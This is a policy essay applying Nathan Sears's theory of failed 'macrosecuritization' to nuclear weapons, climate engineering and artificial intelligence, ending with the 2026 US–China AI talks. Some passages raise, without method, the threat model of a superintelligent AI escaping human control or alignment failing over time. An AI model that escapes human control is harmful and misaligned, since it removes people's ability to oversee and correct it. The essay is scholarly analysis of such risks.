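Uchaev and Kvartalnov attribute the great powers' failure to act together to the state system itself. In their view, a warning that humanity may end implies that history could stop, while sovereign states depend on the assumption that it will continue. States expect to compete, recover and compete again indefinitely, and they ask citizens to die for the country on the understanding that the world will go on. Drawing on Michel Foucault, Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the modern state arose together with this idea of open-ended time. The rulers of absolutist France and early modern England banned prophecies of the apocalypse.

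They expect two responses when a threat such as nuclear war challenges this assumption. People who take the possible end of humanity seriously will try to limit sovereignty, as the Acheson–Lilienthal committee did. Officials who work within the state system will instead "eternalize" the threat by reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

The 2023 article describes several ways of doing this. The strategist Herman Kahn denied that a full nuclear war would end civilization. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative promised a technical escape through a shield against missiles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find a religious version in Vladimir Putin's 2018 remark that Russians would go to paradise as martyrs after a nuclear attack. They read the remark as an ordinary statement of deterrence, but think the promise of an afterlife makes a suicidal threat seem less absurd.

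Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, apply the idea to the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. They conclude that policy makers in a world of states do tend to eternalize global threats. They also define success more strictly than Sears. They judge that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has failed, whereas his survey includes successes on proliferation and nuclear winter.

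Between 1987 and 1992 the Cold War ended and relations between the great powers were unusually good, yet governments agreed on no binding cuts to greenhouse gas emissions. This is easier to explain if the obstacle is the state system, as Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue, than if it is rivalry. But their theory does not easily explain why the same governments acted on the ozone layer in those years without giving up their sovereignty.

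*The Birth of Nuclear Eternity*, a chapter on how people came to see nuclear weapons as permanent, raises another difficulty. It disputes the idea that the weapons had always seemed "here to stay" and presents the 1960s as a decade in which the range of political futures shrank. If people once found it easy to imagine a world without the bomb, the state system alone cannot explain why they stopped.

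### Technological lock-in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* keeps more of Sears's theory but adds an explanation of why states keep a dangerous technology once they have adopted it. Part of the explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its dangers. By the time they agree on the dangers, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to control. In the 1940s people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened all of humanity. By the time the threat was clear, governments had already built their alliances and military plans around the bomb.

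The article's other explanation is the "tragedy of the uncommons", the tendency to neglect disasters that are rare but enormous. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive. The chance of disaster in any single year may be low, so each government can reasonably hope that it will happen under another government. Present-day citizens receive most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and future generations. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, made a similar argument and called deterrence a "front-loaded good".

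Surveys suggest that people are less calculating than that. Many Americans and Russians have thought they had a sizable chance of dying in a nuclear war, but few named it among their country's biggest problems. The sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. Unemployment and inflation seemed more immediate. A politician who has only a few years in office has much the same reason to leave the problem to a successor.

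This helps explain the 1990s, a period that is difficult for Sears. The United States faced no equal and its relations with Russia were fairly good, so the distribution of power was more stable than it had been for decades. The two countries dismantled thousands of warheads, but neither came close to giving up its arsenal. States may have built the bomb because of rivalry and kept it after the rivalry eased because of lock-in. If that is right, better relations between great powers would help most before a technology becomes established.

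The author thinks the same logic probably applies to climate engineering and possibly to artificial intelligence. If governments cooled the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, they might feel free to go on burning fossil fuels, and temperatures could soar if a war or pandemic later interrupted the spraying. The longer they relied on it, the more likely an interruption would become. Bostrom calls a danger that accumulates in this way a "state risk", as opposed to a "transition risk", which passes once a change is safely complete.

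The article's author doubts the common view that superintelligent AI is a transition risk, one that ends once humanity has aligned such a system, meaning that the system reliably does what people intend. Alignment may be slow and messy, and a solution may not last, so the yearly risk could look small while the total kept rising. The author illustrates the temptation to keep taking such risks with an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Competition makes the climbers hurry, but even without competitors, a climber who cared little about the future might keep going.

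## Artificial intelligence as a test of Sears's theory

The third case study in Sears's dissertation is artificial intelligence. According to the abstract, it covers 2014 to the time of writing, so Sears was judging a case that had not ended. He counted it as a failure of macrosecuritization. The 2024 essay that applies his theory to AI cites his point that states had treated the technology as a means to national supremacy.

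Sears, who died in March 2023, meant to return to the subject. Belfield reports in *Nathan Sears* that early that year Sears was proposing a paper called "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics", whose subtitle named two scenarios, "Superintelligence" and "Doomsday Machine". The main title echoes Mearsheimer's best-known book.

### The years Sears studied

This account applies Sears's three variables to the public record, and he may weigh them differently in his own chapter. In 2014 Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people might escape their control. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both warnings were securitizing moves on behalf of humanity.

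The distribution of power was against the researchers who worried about extinction. China was rising fast, and in 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Neither China nor the United States could tell how much military advantage AI would bring, or to whom. US defence institutions took up AI early. Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) counts 696 references to China in the commission's 2019 interim report. The researchers had no comparable official body. As for leaders' beliefs, Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Donald Trump signed an order in 2019 on maintaining American leadership in AI.

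All three variables therefore favoured national securitization, as they had in 1946. It is less certain that rivalry caused the failure. In Sears's formula, leaders fear a rival more than a threat to everyone, which assumes that they fear both. Truman and Stalin knew what had happened at Hiroshima, but a head of government in 2018 could think superintelligence a fantasy and might have ignored Hawking even without a rival. Later years are a better test, because AI systems became far more capable and the heads of the companies building them began to repeat the warning.

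### Whether talk of a race creates one

The 2024 essay came out in July as a reply to *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner had published the month before. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought the United States government would have to run this work as a closely guarded national project. He also thought a lead of a year or two over China would leave a margin for safety, such as six extra months of alignment research at the critical time.

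The essay classes this as national securitization, and its first evidence is vocabulary. "National security" occurs 31 times in *Situational Awareness* and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", one clearly concerns the risk that AI poses to humanity, while three concern an "existential race" with China. Word counts are a crude measure, but Aschenbrenner's stated fears fit the same pattern. He wrote that the scenario that most kept him up at night was China or another adversary stealing the crucial model just before the breakthrough.

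Sears explained past failures, but the essay goes further and claims that describing AI as a race helps to start one. Once officials believe that the nation's survival depends on being first, they will hurry even if the rival is far behind. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and Americans later armed themselves against a "missile gap" that did not exist. This counts against Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead would provide a margin for safety. To build the lead, the government would have to convince itself that losing meant ruin, and it would then find it very hard to slow down and use that margin. Secrecy would also shut out the researchers most likely to object, as it did the atomic scientists.

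The author also sees a danger of war. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack first. But the author also concludes, more hopefully, that governments that are unsure of winning and expect the loser to strike might prefer that nobody build superintelligence. An equal bargain was difficult in 1946 because the United States already had the bomb, but in 2024 no state had superintelligence to give up.

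Readers objected most strongly to the essay's treatment of incentives. One said it presents the matter as a choice between narratives, although governments also face real gains and losses. Aschenbrenner had similarly argued that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of a few months might be permanent. Each side would therefore be tempted to break a treaty and would expect the other to do the same, even if both sincerely wanted to protect humanity. Another reader thought that American politics in mid-2024 left no route to cooperation and saw more promise in approaching national security officials.

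The author admitted overlooking Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, and called instability the strongest argument against a ban on the technology. Whether a treaty would be unstable depends on how states behave. Defensive realists, who think states want only enough power to be safe, would expect them to settle more readily for a balance of power. The author also denied that an unstable treaty would make a national race the best remaining choice. Governments could still regulate AI as they regulate most technologies, and a race would hamper such regulation too. The author conceded that the essay will not convince someone who is confident that cooperation is very difficult, alignment fairly easy and an American lead vital.

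The reader who had raised the issue of incentives still wanted an argument that national securitization is more dangerous on balance than pursuing cooperation, which has its own risks, such as lasting authoritarian rule. The author relied on Sears's cases for this argument. Ten cases are a thin basis for that conclusion, and few of them involved a technology from which its owner stood to gain as much as from AI.

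Some later work answers the objection using its own assumptions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because states defending their own security might find a preemptive strike rational. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws attention to the less familiar risk that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race, in which case the winner would gain nothing.

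Incentives therefore depend partly on beliefs. A government that expects to align a superintelligence in six months has good reason to race, while one that expects to lose control of it has almost none. Much of the dispute falls under Sears's third variable, what leaders believe about threats. Even if two governments both feared losing control, either could still cheat, so each would need to know what the other was doing in its data centres. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that great powers can reach an agreement without providing for such verification.

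### Threats and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans describe the dangers of AI. They tagged passages in 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press, using 30 codes such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization". They looked for the same distinction between threats and risks that Hobson and Corry draw. Threat language, which often names an enemy, justifies extraordinary measures, while risk language justifies precautions.

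Government texts used both. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation accounted for 20.32 per cent of all codings and militarization for 1.60 per cent. In the National Security Commission's report, the figures were 3.34 and 10.67 per cent. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, militarization accounted for 43.7 per cent. Much of this variation follows from each body's job, since a commission on national security will naturally write about adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspect that the governing party matters too, with more threat language in Trump's first term, but they had too few texts to settle the point.

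Most of the technical organizations took humanity as the referent object, though *Situational Awareness* was an exception. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together, also warned of catastrophe for humanity, but they asked for international governance, not emergency powers. The pattern resembles the one Sears described, in which scientists speak for humanity and security institutions for the nation. But the study covers a single country, so it cannot show how great powers react to each other.

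Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disagree with Sears on one point. They think the choice of referent object matters less than how a government describes the danger and how it responds. A state worried about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen might require developers to build in safeguards, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make other countries safer too. If the US government made American companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it would also keep those models from terrorists. National securitization does the most harm when the threat is a rival's progress, because the obvious response is to develop AI faster. Their argument is a useful correction to Sears's theory, and it explains Nixon's decision on biological weapons better than a contest between two narratives does.

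Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour managing AI through ordinary regulation. The Biden order, for example, required developers of very large models to report on their training and test results, much as makers of drugs and aircraft must report to regulators. They grant that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent, and that a system for registering, monitoring and controlling every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Anyone who thinks the danger is as grave as Sears did may want that kind of control, and may find ordinary regulation inadequate even if it is easier to achieve.

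### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

Sears died three years before Trump and Xi Jinping took up AI, so the comparison that follows applies his theory but is not his own judgement. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

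Xi came to Washington in September. That week Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Meanwhile his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, as Roytburg (2026) described in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit, the two countries agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

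Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

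Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance. The two leaders nevertheless agreed to keep a trade truce that was due to expire in January.

Of all these events, the new chip restrictions fit Sears's theory best. The United States made it harder for China to obtain computing power shortly before Trump discussed a common danger with Xi, although looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. Trump's beliefs also fit the theory. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) mentions that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and on Sears's account a leader who dismisses a danger is unlikely to sacrifice an advantage to prevent it. Neither government announced any limit on how powerful its AI systems may become.

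The incident channel and the understanding on military AI are harder to explain. The talks went ahead even though the rivalry was intense and the American president was sceptical of the danger. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Sears described two narratives competing until one prevails, but here one administration acted on both at once.

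A defender of Sears could cite the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which made an accidental war less likely but did not stop either side from building more missiles. By Sears's definition, the agreements of 2026 would still count as a failure because they do too little to reduce the danger. But that standard would make almost any modest agreement a failure, which would make the theory very hard to refute. A version that is easier to refute would predict that rivals will agree to talk and to warn each other, but will not give up an advantage. The events of 2026 fit that version so far. If the rivals agreed to verified limits on the most powerful systems while their rivalry was still this strong, that would count heavily against it.

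Sears's second variable, the influence of domestic actors, works differently here than it did in 1946. The army already had the bomb when the atomic scientists asked for international control, whereas AI companies still hold their own technology. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, went to the UN Security Council to ask for shared rules. Amodei suggested starting with a measure every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then developing ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Altman said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which weakens the claim that competition leaves no choice. Both companies also have money at stake. Roytburg observes that the rules they propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

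The talks also show how hard it is to tell which narrative a government holds. Nixon spoke publicly about mankind while his advisers weighed American advantage. In September 2026, by contrast, Trump rejected international control in public while his Treasury secretary worked on a joint channel. Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". He may have meant it, but saying so also let Beijing look like the responsible party. Pakistan, which belongs to a 29-country AI organization that China launched in July, warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology.

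Another explanation depends less on rivalry. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared how the United States, the European Union and China treat AI as a security matter. They found that all three use words such as "safety" and "risk" but mean different things by them, and so have no shared object to regulate. The September agreement offers a small example, though the difference is only in the label. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI". "Human control" could cause more trouble, since it might mean an officer approving each strike or a company being able to shut down its own system. If Guo and Zhang are right, Washington and Beijing could end their rivalry and still have to agree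 on what they were trying to control.
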